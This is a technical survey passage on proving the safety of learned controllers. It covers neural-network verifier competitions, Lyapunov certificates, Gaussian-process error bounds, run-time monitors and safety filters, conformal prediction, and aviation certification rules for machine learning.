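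The competition uses 186 pairs of a network and a property and allows 116 seconds for each. The property holds in 139 pairs and fails in 47. In 2026 three tools solved all 186, mostly within seconds. Trying every pattern of active and inactive units would take 2³⁰⁰ branches, so nearly all of a tool's work is avoiding branches. A deliberately simple tool that used linear bounds without branching proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

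The table shows how the overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, did on some of the other problems. A case is one network with one property to prove or disprove.

| Problem | Parameters in the network | Inputs | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Camera-based controller for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
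| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The image classifier is about two thousand times as large as the transformers, but its properties cover only small changes to a given picture, sometimes to a single pixel. The transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the people who set the problem had removed the easy cases.

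The safety certificates are closer to what a control engineer needs, because the property must hold for every state in the permitted region and each network already contains the plant's dynamics, the constraints and the controller. Three tools settled all 12 cases and found six certificates valid and six invalid.

The quadrotor problem avoids trigonometric functions by replacing the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. Two tools settled all 80 cases, but their proofs apply only to this approximation. They do not account for its error or for the difference between the equations and a real quadrotor.

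Something similar holds for the taxiing aircraft, whose controller sees the taxiway through a camera. Nobody can write down a formula for all the images the camera might record, so the researchers trained a second network to generate images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Chaining the two networks gives a single network with only four inputs, which nine of the tools could handle completely. This avoids the difficulty that images cause for Gaussian processes. But the proof does not cover a shadow or a puddle that the generating network never produces, so the camera model needs an error bound just as the plant model does.

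### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers have faults, which can make their proofs unreliable. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that the judges counted as incorrect, and the tool in fourth place gave 94. Some of these answers were invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs. The judges can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so the true number of incorrect answers may be higher. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proving all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. The designers of that benchmark warn that it may not expose unsound tools, because they removed most of the cases with counterexamples.

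One remedy is to make the verifier produce a proof that a simpler program can check. In a branch where every unit is known to be active or inactive, a counterexample would have to satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The verifier can show that none exists by supplying multipliers that make the inequalities add up to a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. Checking the multipliers takes only simple arithmetic, even though finding them is hard. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues present such a checker, written in a theorem prover so that they could prove the checker itself correct. The competition's organisers want to require such proofs eventually.

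General proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq check every step of an argument, but they are hard to apply to neural networks. Daggitt (2026) explains that just writing down a network with tens of millions of parameters may crash them, and that the popular software library PyTorch has more than 3,500 types of operator to define.

Rounding is a separate problem, because many verification methods assume exact real numbers, while a computer on board a drone rounds at every operation. A property that holds with a margin of 0.1 will usually still hold after rounding, but one with a very small margin may not. In the competition, the same counterexample could pass or fail depending on which software computed the network's output, so the organisers fixed one version and treated violations within 0.0001 of the limit separately. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025)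 poses the problem for the code that actually runs. It provides 912 pieces of C code, from single units to whole networks, each already known to be safe or unsafe.

AI has already made verifiers much less work to build. The coding agent Claude Code wrote Vibecheck, the tool that came second, over two months under the direction of Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak. Vibecheck scored 2,279 points, compared with 2,344 for the winner and 1,814 for the third-placed tool, and gave no incorrect answer in the main track. These test results are good evidence that the program is correct, but they do not prove it.

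### Training a controller together with its certificate

Verification tells an engineer whether a given network is safe, but most networks trained only for performance will not come with a Lyapunov function. One answer is to train a second network to be that function. Chang and colleagues popularised the approach in 2019 with a method called neural Lyapunov control. It works in a loop:

1. Train a controller π and a function V on sampled states, with a penalty wherever V fails to be positive or fails to decrease.
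2. Let a solver search the whole region for a state that violates either condition.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and train again.
4. If it proves that there is none, stop.

A badly trained candidate slows the loop but cannot pass the check. The loop may also run forever, leaving the engineer with neither a certificate nor a proof that the plant cannot be stabilised.

According to Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, several earlier studies of this kind assumed exact dynamics without disturbances, and some used networks of only two layers because of what their solvers could handle. Their own method allows a disturbance d in the dynamics,

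dx/dt = f(x, π(x)) + Gd,

where the matrix G says which state variables the disturbance affects, and the size of d is at most a known function ε(x). The worst disturbance pushes V upwards as steeply as possible, so V decreases for certain if

∇V · f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V G‖ ε(x) < 0,

where ∇V is the slope of V in each direction. As with any persistent disturbance, the state may end up only near the target, so the method requires the decrease only outside a small ball around it.

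Wei and colleagues assume that ε(x) is known. A GP error bound βσ(x) has the same form, so an engineer could learn the plant's unknown part with a Gaussian process, use the bound as ε(x) in this method and obtain a neural controller with a guarantee for the real plant. The guarantee would depend on the usual assumptions about the norm and the kernel.

Their main contribution is a faster check. They build both networks with Lipschitz constants bounded in advance, which also bounds the second and third derivatives of V. The verifier divides the region into small boxes, approximates the condition in each and adds a bound on the approximation error. In a box of radius r, with all the relevant derivatives at most 1, this error bound is r for a constant approximation, r²/2 for a linear one and r³/6 for a quadratic one. To keep it at most 0.01, the radius can be 0.01, 0.14 or 0.39, respectively.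 With six state variables and a region that extends one unit in each direction, the verifier then needs roughly a trillion boxes, 125,000 or 280. The widely used solver dReal, by contrast, uses only the crudest kind of bound and runs on ordinary processors rather than graphics cards.

Wei and colleagues tested the method in simulation on six plants, including a cart-pole, a robot arm and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They acknowledge that the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of state variables. Other recent examples are similar in size. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) trains a controller that uses a magnet to hold an iron ball at a set height. This plant has three state variables, and the paper uses dReal to confirm the Lyapunov conditions throughout a region.

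The method used for the iron-ball controller writes the plant's dynamics as a combination of chosen functions and computes the coefficients from data, because it has no equations for the plant. dReal checks the conditions for this learned model. If the true dynamics contain a term that the chosen functions cannot represent, the certificate is valid for a slightly different plant.

### Gaussian processes with neural-network kernels

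A deep kernel combines the two approaches. A neural network ψ first converts the inputs into a few features, and an ordinary kernel then compares the features:

k_deep(x, x') = k(ψ(x), ψ(x')).

The formulas for μ and σ stay the same, so the uncertainty still has a closed form. If the network has learned which states behave alike, a measurement at one state also reduces the uncertainty at states that behave like it.

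Reed and colleagues compared deep kernels with the squared exponential kernel on simulated plants with two to five state variables. For a car with five state variables, the average error bound at 95 percent probability, summed over those variables, fell from 5.60 with the squared exponential kernel to 0.46 with a deep kernel. For a bound that holds with certainty, it fell from 10.33 to 1.48. The model's actual error also fell, from 0.51 to 0.06.

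Reed and colleagues then used the models to bound the probability that a pendulum stays within safe limits. The proof needs a barrier function that is at least 1 at every unsafe state and close to 0 at the start. If the function's expected value rises by at most c per step, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within N steps is at most about cN. With their probabilistic error bound, c was 0.000001, and they report a safety probability of 99.9 percent over ten steps, with 95 percent confidence. With their error bound that holds with certainty, c was 0.077, which guarantees a safety probability of only 23 percent over ten steps. An older bound of that kind gave a c of 0.499, which guarantees nothing from the third step on.

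The 99.9 percent figure has a weakness that the 23 percent figure does not. It relies on the probabilistic bound holding throughout whole regions of states, but, as Teutsch and colleagues objected, that bound has been proved only for one point at a time.

Both figures also depend on the norm. The error bound requires the plant's unknown function to have a limited norm with respect to the deep kernel, and a deep kernel can make this impossible. If ψ gives two states the same features, every function in that kernel's space must have the same value at both. Suppose a network trained on the cart's data learns the feature ψ(x) = |x|, perhaps because the track looked symmetric in the few places where the engineer measured it. With a noise variance of 0.01, one measurement at 0.3 then reduces the standard deviation at −0.3 to 0.10, whereas the ordinary kernel would leave it at 0.56. If the track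 is not symmetric, no finite norm bound is large enough, and the narrow interval at −0.3 can be badly wrong.

Reed and colleagues reuse the standard kernel's norm bound for deep kernels. They argue that deep kernels tend to correlate data more effectively, so it is "reasonable to expect" that the norm does not increase. This argument rests on plausibility, and the cart example shows how it can fail. An engineer who struggles to judge the norm for a standard kernel will struggle more when the kernel contains a trained network.

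The kernel must also not depend on the measured values used for the prediction. The engineer can ensure this by training ψ on one data set, freezing ψ, and computing μ and σ from another data set. This makes the kernel legitimate but does not show that the plant fits it.

### Is expressive power the enemy of verification?

Researchers often say that the more kinds of function a model can represent, the harder it is to prove anything about it. NP-completeness and loose bounds seem to support this, as do the compromises designers make. Wei and colleagues accept that their Lipschitz-limited networks can represent fewer functions than unconstrained ones, in return for a faster check. Drgoňa and colleagues discuss networks that are convex by construction, which can give a learned energy function its minimum at a chosen state, but note that convexity can be too restrictive.

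The most direct measurements of how well neural networks can be verified come from image classifiers. The networks in the next table were all trained to be easy to verify, and the wide versions have more units per layer. Proven accuracy is the share of test images for which α,β-CROWN proved within 1,000 seconds that no small change to the pixels would make the network's answer wrong.

| Image set and largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Proven accuracy | Undecided |
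|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

In the first pair, the wide network is more accurate but has a lower proven accuracy, which is consistent with the trade-off. But much of the gap may come from the verifier. If all the undecided images were safe, the wide network would reach 74.6 percent and the standard one 72.6. In the second pair the difference is small, and on TinyImageNet the wide network is better on both measures. The table also shows that demanding any robustness greatly reduces accuracy, since ordinary networks classify well over 90 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

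Two networks can compute exactly the same function and differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, which is the strongest evidence against a general law. The network relu(x) − relu(x) computes the constant 0, the least expressive function possible, yet intervals fail on it. One of the competition's problem sets uses a program called ReluSplitter to rewrite networks as equivalent ones with more undecided units. Of the set's 120 cases, which also include some original networks, the simple tool without branching solved 52 and the two best tools solved all. Difficulty therefore depends on how the function is written as a network and on the tool used to verify it, as well as on what the function can express.

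Network size is less of a problem for verification in control, where the networks can be small. A controller with six inputs does not need 138 million parameters, and networks can be trained to be easier to verify. The number of state variables is a more serious limit, because a safety certificate must hold throughout a region of the state space, not only near a few test points.

Gaussian processes are a different kind of counterexample, because they can be about as expressive as a model can be and still have an error bound short enough to write on one line. As Reed and colleagues note, the functions in the squared exponential kernel's space are dense in the continuous functions, so they can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired.

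However, a close approximation may need a very large norm, as it did for the step in the cart's track, and allowing for a larger norm widens the error bound. So although a Gaussian process can approximate almost any function, it gives a useful guarantee only if the engineer is willing to assume that the plant is smooth.

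## Can safety be guaranteed without analysing the learner?

Safety can be guaranteed without analysing the learner if the learned controller only proposes commands and a simpler component decides whether they reach the plant. The proof then covers that component, a backup controller and the plant. It holds whatever the learner proposes, even if the learner is still changing. Verifying a neural network directly requires its weights, a capable tool and a network that is safe, but this approach requires none of them.

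### A monitor with a simple backup

The best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, has three parts. An advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. A baseline controller performs modestly but provably keeps the plant within a safe region. A decision module switches between them. The module only has to establish that the baseline controller could still keep the plant safe after the advanced controller's command has taken effect, not that the command is good, which may be impossible to establish.

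Take the cart again, with the model x + u and an error of at most 0.2. Under the baseline controller u = −0.5x, the interval |x| ≤ 0.45 is invariant, because from its edge the cart moves to at most 0.225 + 0.2 = 0.425. The decision module passes a learned command u if

|x + u| + 0.2 ≤ 0.45

and applies −0.5x otherwise. At x = 0.3, the command −0.1 passes, since the cart ends up at most 0.4 from the middle. The command +0.1 could take it to 0.6, so the baseline controller acts instead and leaves it somewhere between −0.05 and 0.35. Every step ends inside the interval, so the cart never hits the walls at 0.5, even if the learned commands come from a random number generator.

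However, the guarantee still depends on the error bound of 0.2, which also determines how much room the learner has. The learner may aim for positions up to 0.25 from the middle with a bound of 0.2, and up to 0.40 with a bound of 0.05.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International describes it in F3269. A safety monitor checks a "complex function", or the function's effect on the aircraft. If the function malfunctions or drives the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disengages it and starts a recovery function. Developers may use run-time assurance instead of design-time assurance or in addition to it. The worked examples in the current edition (ASTM International, 2021) include a machine-learning autopilot and an adaptive flight controller based on a neural network.

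According to NASA slides, the standard, first published in October 2017, originated in the agency's work on small drones. That work combined several monitors, including ones for terrain, geographic boundaries and forced landings. Monitors can conflict, for instance when the only way to clear a hill is to leave the permitted airspace, so NASA also worked on rules for when to put safety above the mission and human life above the vehicle.

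One example in service is the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system. When the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, the system takes over from the pilot, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then hands back control. In this case the complex function is the pilot, whom engineers cannot verify.

Whether such a takeover is safe depends on only a few numbers. An aircraft that descends at 100 metres per second and can accelerate upwards at 40 metres per second squared loses 125 metres before it levels out. Every tenth of a second of delay adds another 10 metres to that loss. The monitor must act early enough for the recovery to succeed, but not so early that it interrupts pilots who are flying low on purpose.

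### Predictive safety filters

Simplex normally requires a safe region that somebody has computed in advance, and for plants with many state variables this is often impractical. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, instead compute a backup plan for the current state at every time step. Given the learned command u_L, their filter looks for a sequence of commands u₀, …, u_N₋₁ that

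makes ‖u_L − u₀‖ as small as possible,

while every predicted state and command meets its constraints and the last state lies in X_safe, which has a known safe controller, as in the method of Koller and colleagues. The filter applies u₀ and solves the problem again at the next step. If a safe plan can start with the learned command, the smallest distance is zero and the command passes unchanged.

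Suppose first that the model is exact and that the filter has just found a plan. After the plant executes u₀, it is at the predicted state x₁. The remaining commands u₁, …, u_N₋₁ still take it safely into X_safe, and the known controller supplies one more command that keeps it there. These commands form a new plan of full length, so the filter has a solution at the next step no matter what the learner proposes. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so one feasible plan at the start is enough to keep the plant safe forever.

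Consider a car driving at 10 metres per second that can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared. X_safe contains the states in which the car stands still in front of an obstacle. The learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared for the next half second. Including the distance covered in that half second, the car would need 15.3 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 20 metres away, the filter lets the command through. If it is 12 metres away, the filter replaces the command with the nearest safe one, which is to brake at 1.4 metres per second squared. A Simplex monitor whose baseline controller is an emergency stop would brake at 6 metres per second squared.

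Wabersich and colleagues observe that a short plan is often enough for safety even when good performance requires a much longer one. For example, to check that a car can stop, the filter only has to plan to the end of the braking manoeuvre, while a comfortable ride requires anticipating much more of the road.

Real plants deviate from their models, so the plant may not arrive at x₁. The full method therefore plans for a nominal state that follows a linear model exactly, while a feedback controller keeps the real plant close to it. The constraints on the nominal state are tighter, to leave room for the gap between the two. The filter never resets the nominal state to the measured one, so it still has a plan even after an unusually strong gust. The engineer must still supply a bound on the model's error. Wabersich and colleagues derive one from Bayesian linear regression and note that a Gaussian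 process bound would also work.

They tested the filter on a simulated car that had to stay within 1 metre of the middle of a narrow road while an ordinary optimiser tuned its controller. The filter planned 3 seconds ahead, using a model fitted to 30 seconds of driving, and tightened the limit to 0.87 metres. The car often left the road during the first 30 episodes without the filter, but every episode with it was safe. The theorem guarantees only that the constraints hold with a probability of 98 percent at each step, which would allow about one violation on average over an episode of 60 steps.

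Across 100 experiments, learning with the filter was slightly slower and ended with slightly worse performance. Wabersich and colleagues consider some loss inevitable when a filter restricts the commands. The filter can also slow learning because the plant no longer responds smoothly to the learner's proposed commands. One remedy is to penalise the learner in proportion to the square of each correction.

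### L1 adaptive control

A monitor takes control away from the learner. L1 adaptive control, named after a mathematical norm, leaves the learned plan in place and limits how far the plant can stray from it. Gahlawat, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2020), in *Contraction L1-Adaptive Control using Gaussian Processes*, consider plants of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)(u + h(t, x)),

where f and B are known and h is an unknown force that the command could in principle cancel. A predictor runs alongside the plant, and the gap between predicted and measured states drives a fast estimate of h. The controller subtracts this estimate from its command, but only after a low-pass filter has removed the rapid fluctuations. The filter guards against the kind of instability that Rohrs and colleagues found.

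The simplest case is dx/dt = u + h, where the controller should hold x at zero. Let the command be −kx minus the filtered estimate, and suppose that the estimate is almost exact. The part r of the force that the controller fails to cancel then follows

dr/dt = −ωr + dh/dt,

where ω is the filter's bandwidth. If h changes at a rate of at most d, r settles within d/ω and x within d/(kω). With d = 1 metre per second squared, k = 2 and ω = 10 per second, x ends up within 5 centimetres of zero.

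The general theorem guarantees that the plant stays within a tube around any trajectory that a planner computes from the known part of the model. The engineer can compute the tube's radius in advance. The theorem requires limits on how large h can be and how fast it can change, and the filter's bandwidth and the speed of adaptation must be high enough.

A larger bandwidth narrows the tube but makes the loop less tolerant of delays. Learning can narrow the tube without this drawback. Gahlawat and colleagues add a Gaussian process's prediction of h to the model, so the adaptive controller only has to cancel the prediction error. If this error changes a fifth as fast as h does, the tube narrows from 5 centimetres to 1 centimetre with the same filter.

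With the original tube, safety holds regardless of the quality of the learned model, because that tube uses only the limits assumed in advance. The narrower tube uses an error bound like that of Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, which relies on a known prior. An engineer who doubts the kernel can keep the original tube, but loses the gain in precision.

L1 control has flown on crewed aircraft. *Safe Learning and Control with L1-Adaptation* (Hovakimyan, 2021) lists tests on a Learjet and an F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base. Engineers can change the Learjet's handling in flight, and the controller restored safe and consistent handling. Hovakimyan is one of the method's developers. The Learjet results date from 2017, before Gahlawat and colleagues added the Gaussian process.

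### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a list of past errors to compute an error bound for any predictor, including a Gaussian process, a neural network or guesswork. Suppose an engineer has recorded 99 errors of the cart's model on data not used to train it. For 95 percent coverage, the engineer sorts the errors by size and takes the 95th smallest as the bound.

The proof only involves counting. Assume that the next error and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Ignoring ties, the next error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the bound only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5 percent. The proof doesn't require a kernel, a norm or any knowledge of how the predictor works.

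The 95 percent is an average over the possible lists of past errors as well as over the next error. About one list in twenty gives a bound that holds less than 91 percent of the time. The bound also covers only a single prediction. To limit the total risk to 5 percent over a run of 100 steps, the engineer can allow each step a risk of 0.05 percent, but this requires at least 1,999 past errors. A better way is to treat each run as one data point and record only its largest error. After 99 runs, the 95th smallest of these values bounds every error in the next run with 95 percent probability, however strongly the errors within a run depend on each other.

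### When feedback changes the errors

The past and future errors must come from the same closed loop, and using the bound in a controller can break this condition. Suppose the 99 errors come from a cautious controller that kept the cart within 10 centimetres of the middle, where the model is good, and the bound is 0.05. An engineer who trusts this bound designs a bolder controller that drives up to 0.4 from the middle. If the model is wrong by 0.35 there, the cart hits the wall. The new errors are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, because the engineer used the bound to design a controller that takes the cart to different states. Vignola and colleagues note that conformal prediction typically gives guarantees "post-hoc". A bound for a controller that is already fixed does not automatically hold for a new one.

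The simplest fix is to freeze the new controller and collect another 99 runs with it. The conformal bound does not cover those runs, so they have to take place in a simulator or under a monitor.

Another repair is to limit how much switching from the old controller to the new one changes the probability of any event. If no probability changes by more than 2 percentage points, coverage for a whole run that started at 95 percent stays at or above 93 percent. But the engineer generally needs a model of the plant to show that the change is this small.

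Reweighting old runs can avoid the need for a plant model. Each run's weight is its probability under the new controller divided by its probability under the old one. If both controllers choose their commands partly at random, with known probabilities, the plant's probabilities cancel out of this ratio. The old controller must have had some chance of trying everything the new one does. The ratios for each step multiply over a run, so a factor of 1.1 per step becomes 117 after 50 steps, and a handful of old runs can carry nearly all the weight.

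The bound can also adapt during operation. After each step, the controller raises the bound q by 0.95η if the error exceeded it and lowers q by 0.05η if not, where η is a small step size. Adding up T such changes gives

number of misses = 0.05T + (final q − initial q)/η.

If the errors have any upper limit, q stays within a fixed range, so the long-run share of misses approaches 5 percent without any assumption of exchangeability. This holds only for the average over time, so all the misses could occur while the cart is next to a wall.

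### A Gaussian process that decides when to intervene

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) combines a backup controller with a learned model of the plant. The learned policy is a neural network, and the backup is a linear controller with an invariant set computed in advance. Before each step, the method uses a Gaussian process to predict what would happen if the learned command were applied once and the backup then took over. If the predicted ellipsoids all lie within the constraints and the last one lies inside the invariant set, the method applies the learned command. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

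The risks of the individual steps add up. If each step has a risk of at most one in 10,000, a run of 200 steps is safe with at least 98 percent probability, and a run of 1,000 steps with at least 90 percent.

Goodall tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. At the end of training, the shield had a perfect safety record on all ten. For five of the tasks, the table compares the shield with a Lagrangian method, which only penalises violations. Rewards can be compared only within a row.

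| Task | Reward with shield | Reward, Lagrangian method | Safe runs, Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 91.3 | 73.2 | 88% |
| Balance a pole while moving at a target speed | 30.7 | 171.0 | 81% |
| Steer around an obstacle (second layout) | 22.9 | 34.2 | 0% |
| Reach a target without speeding | 23.0 | 22.9 | 0% |
| Hop forward on one leg | 1,000 | 624 | 0% |

On the hill task, the shielded learner was safer and performed better. On the moving-pole task, it earned less than a fifth of the Lagrangian method's reward. The two methods learn differently, so the shield may not explain the whole gap. But two other shielding methods earned only 43 and 65 points on the same task, even though Goodall gave them the plant's exact equations.

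The hopping robot shows that a shield can keep a system safe while preventing it from doing its task. The robot has 11 state variables, and the invariant set around its upright position was so small that the shield intervened at every step. The robot earned the 1,000 points for staying upright and none for moving forward. Goodall had checked each candidate size with 256 simulated runs, so even this small set was not proven to be invariant.

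Goodall also reports safety violations early in training, before the Gaussian process was accurate. The theorem assumes a well-calibrated model, so it does not rule out these violations. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to make exploration safe, since a new machine has the least data when it starts to explore.

The theorem also assumes that the predicted distributions stay Gaussian over several steps, an approximation that Koller and colleagues avoided. Goodall tested this assumption with 5,000 samples per predicted step. In the obstacle tasks, the later steps consistently failed the test, though with so many samples even a slight deviation can cause a failure. The test is also a weak check on the risks that matter, because an event with a probability of one in 10,000 occurs on average only 0.5 times in 5,000 samples.

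The default ellipsoids are also too small to support the guarantee of 98 percent. They extend 3.82 standard deviations from their centre, which keeps the risk of crossing one flat boundary at one moment below one in 10,000. But for a plant with four state variables, such an ellipsoid contains 99.4 percent of a Gaussian distribution, not 99.99. A recovery also involves several boundaries and up to a hundred predicted steps, and their risks add up. Larger ellipsoids would make the shield more cautious.

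The Gaussian formula's advantage over simulation is its speed. Showing with 99 percent confidence that a recovery fails less than once in 10,000 times takes about 46,000 simulated recoveries without a failure. For 20 predicted steps of the pole-balancing task, sampling 5,000 recoveries took 36 seconds and the formula took 1.7 seconds, which is still too slow to balance a real pole.

### Does this make analysable models unnecessary?

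These designs show that a safety proof need not cover the part that learns. The cart's monitor works with any learned controller, and the conformal bound works with any predictor. But the designs still require analysis of the plant, the backup controller or the sampling. Someone has to justify the 0.2 in the monitor's rule, the limits on h in L1 control, or the assumption that future runs will resemble the recorded ones, and the backup controller needs its own proof.

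Moving the analysis from the learner to a safety filter helps if safety requires only a coarse model. A controller that drives a car well at its limits needs an accurate model of tyre grip at every speed and steering angle, but a filter that only has to stop the car in time needs just a lower bound on its braking deceleration. Suppose the brakes achieve 6 metres per second squared, but the engineer can guarantee only 4. At 10 metres per second, the filter then allows 12.5 metres for stopping instead of 8.3. A delivery robot has room for the extra 4 metres. At 50 metres per second, the difference is 104 metres, which would make a racing car uncompetitive.

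A monitor also makes it easier to update the learner. The proof for the cart does not depend on the learned controller, so the maker can retrain the controller every night, or let it learn while driving, without redoing the proof. But the monitor has to stay. In Goodall's experiments, the learned policy was still unsafe without it at the end of training.

A backup controller helps little if it is as hard to design as the main controller. Stopping is a simple backup for a car, but a hopping robot's backup has to keep it balanced. A monitor also doesn't help if its measurements come from the component it is supposed to guard against. For example, if a neural network estimates the distance to an obstacle from camera images, a safety filter that uses this estimate is only as reliable as the network.

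A Gaussian process is most useful between these extremes, where a backup exists but the coarse error bound leaves the learner too little room to act. The Gaussian process's bound applies to the plant, so the policy can remain a network that nobody has analysed. Measurements that tighten the cart's error bound give the learner more room, but the extra room is guaranteed to be safe only if the kernel and the norm bound are right.

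## What do regulators ask of a learning controller?

Regulators in aviation, road transport and medicine mostly want evidence about how a company built and tested its product and how it will monitor the product in use. None of the main rules requires a theorem about the closed loop. Aviation comes closest, because its authorities have had to work out what could replace the line-by-line checks they apply to ordinary software.

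### How aviation assures ordinary software

Makers of airborne software normally follow DO-178C, a standard accepted by both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA). It grades software by the worst effect a failure could have and requires more evidence for higher grades.

Suppose that a requirement calls for an alarm whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A programmer turns this into one line of code:

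if altitude < 500 and gear is up, sound the alarm.

An examiner can trace a line of code back to its requirement and forward to its tests. The maker writes the tests from the requirements and then measures how much of the code they run. Code that the tests never run indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or a line that should not be there.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover | Tests for the alarm |
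|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | Each condition changes the outcome on its own | 3 |
| B | Hazardous | Each decision comes out both ways | 2 |
| C | Major | Each statement runs | 1 |
| D | Minor | No set share of the code | – |

The three tests at level A are low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down. Level E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety, needs no such evidence.

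Learned parameters do not fit this scheme, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The program that evaluates a neural network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and practically all of it runs for every input. A single test case can therefore achieve 100 percent coverage without showing how the network behaves on other inputs. An examiner can trace the loop to a requirement, but the behavior comes from the weights, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight implements. An ordinary flight controller also contains tuned numbers, but only a few, and an engineer can explain what each is for.

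A Gaussian process is no easier to fit into DO-178C, even though control theorists can analyse it. The few lines of matrix arithmetic that compute μ also run for every input, and every stored measurement can influence every prediction. An error bound doesn't make it easier to trace the code to its requirements.

### Learning assurance

In its first guidance on machine learning, EASA set out the idea of learning assurance, which shifts the examination from the code to the data and the training. According to a passage quoted in Aviation Today (2021), the main challenge is to guarantee that a model trained on sampled data will also perform adequately on operational data it has never seen. The aim was to open the black box "as much as practicable".

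Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describe what an applicant must do. The applicant must define quality requirements for its data, including completeness and correct labels, and verify that the data meet them. It must document every step from the raw data to the delivered model, so that an auditor can reconstruct how any version was produced. The model must meet its performance targets on independent data and tolerate small disturbances of its inputs. The applicant must also explain the model's outputs, in technical terms to engineers and in usable terms to pilots.

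Training and operation stay separate, so the model used in flight is a frozen copy under configuration control. The applicant must show that moving it to the aircraft's computer does not degrade it. For example, storing weights between −1 and 1 in 8 bits instead of 32 can shift each weight by up to 0.004, so a unit that sums 100 inputs of size 1 could be off by up to 0.4.

All of this evidence applies to a declared operating domain. For a delivery drone, the domain might include winds of up to 10 metres per second and parcels of up to 2 kilograms. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) treats defining this domain as a central part of learning assurance. Nobody can trace an output to a rule, so the maker shows instead that the output occurred under conditions the evidence covers.

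Such a domain is hard to cover for a controller because the ranges for wind and weight include combinations that may never occur in the data, such as a full load in the strongest wind. A retrained controller can also reach speeds and tilts that the old data do not cover, even within the declared wind and weight limits.

### What a generalisation bound can promise

EASA's objective LM-04 requires quantifiable generalisation bounds, which is the closest the aviation guidance comes to requiring a theorem. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that applicants typically combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis, such as measures of a model's complexity.

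The simplest bound of this kind concerns a frozen model and n independent test cases drawn from the conditions it will meet in service. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true failure rate ≤ failure rate in the tests + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 10,000 tests and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.015, so a model that failed in 0.2 percent of the tests has a true failure rate of at most 1.7 percent. The formula works for any model.

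A bound that uses the training data instead must hold for every model that training could have selected. If there are M of these, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(M/δ). A small network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. With 10,000 training examples, the last term is then 1.05, so the bound is useless because no failure rate exceeds 1. A million examples reduce the term to 0.11. More refined complexity measures can make it smaller, but using separate test data is a much easier way to do so.

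Both formulas bound only an average over the operating conditions, whereas a safety proof requires a bound that holds at every point of a region. Bezzecchi and colleagues say LM-04 is meant to show that the model "will not fail under new inputs", but bounds on an average failure rate cannot show that.

EASA itself had no settled way to meet the objective, so it managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, to find practical methods. The final report covers how representative the data are, guarantees of generalisation, and the robustness of models and learning algorithms.

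### Where the European rules stand

None of this guidance is binding yet. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024, states that it is not "definitive or detailed guidance". Until formal rules exist, EASA can apply its objectives to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for products that the existing rules did not foresee. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, has also written a special condition, *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, which finds that the current specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

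EASA published its first proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, where it looks for patterns without them. Reinforcement learning is to follow later. The proposal is limited to AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual parts of aviation. The task's terms of reference list rules on subjects including pilot licensing, air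 traffic control and aerodromes.

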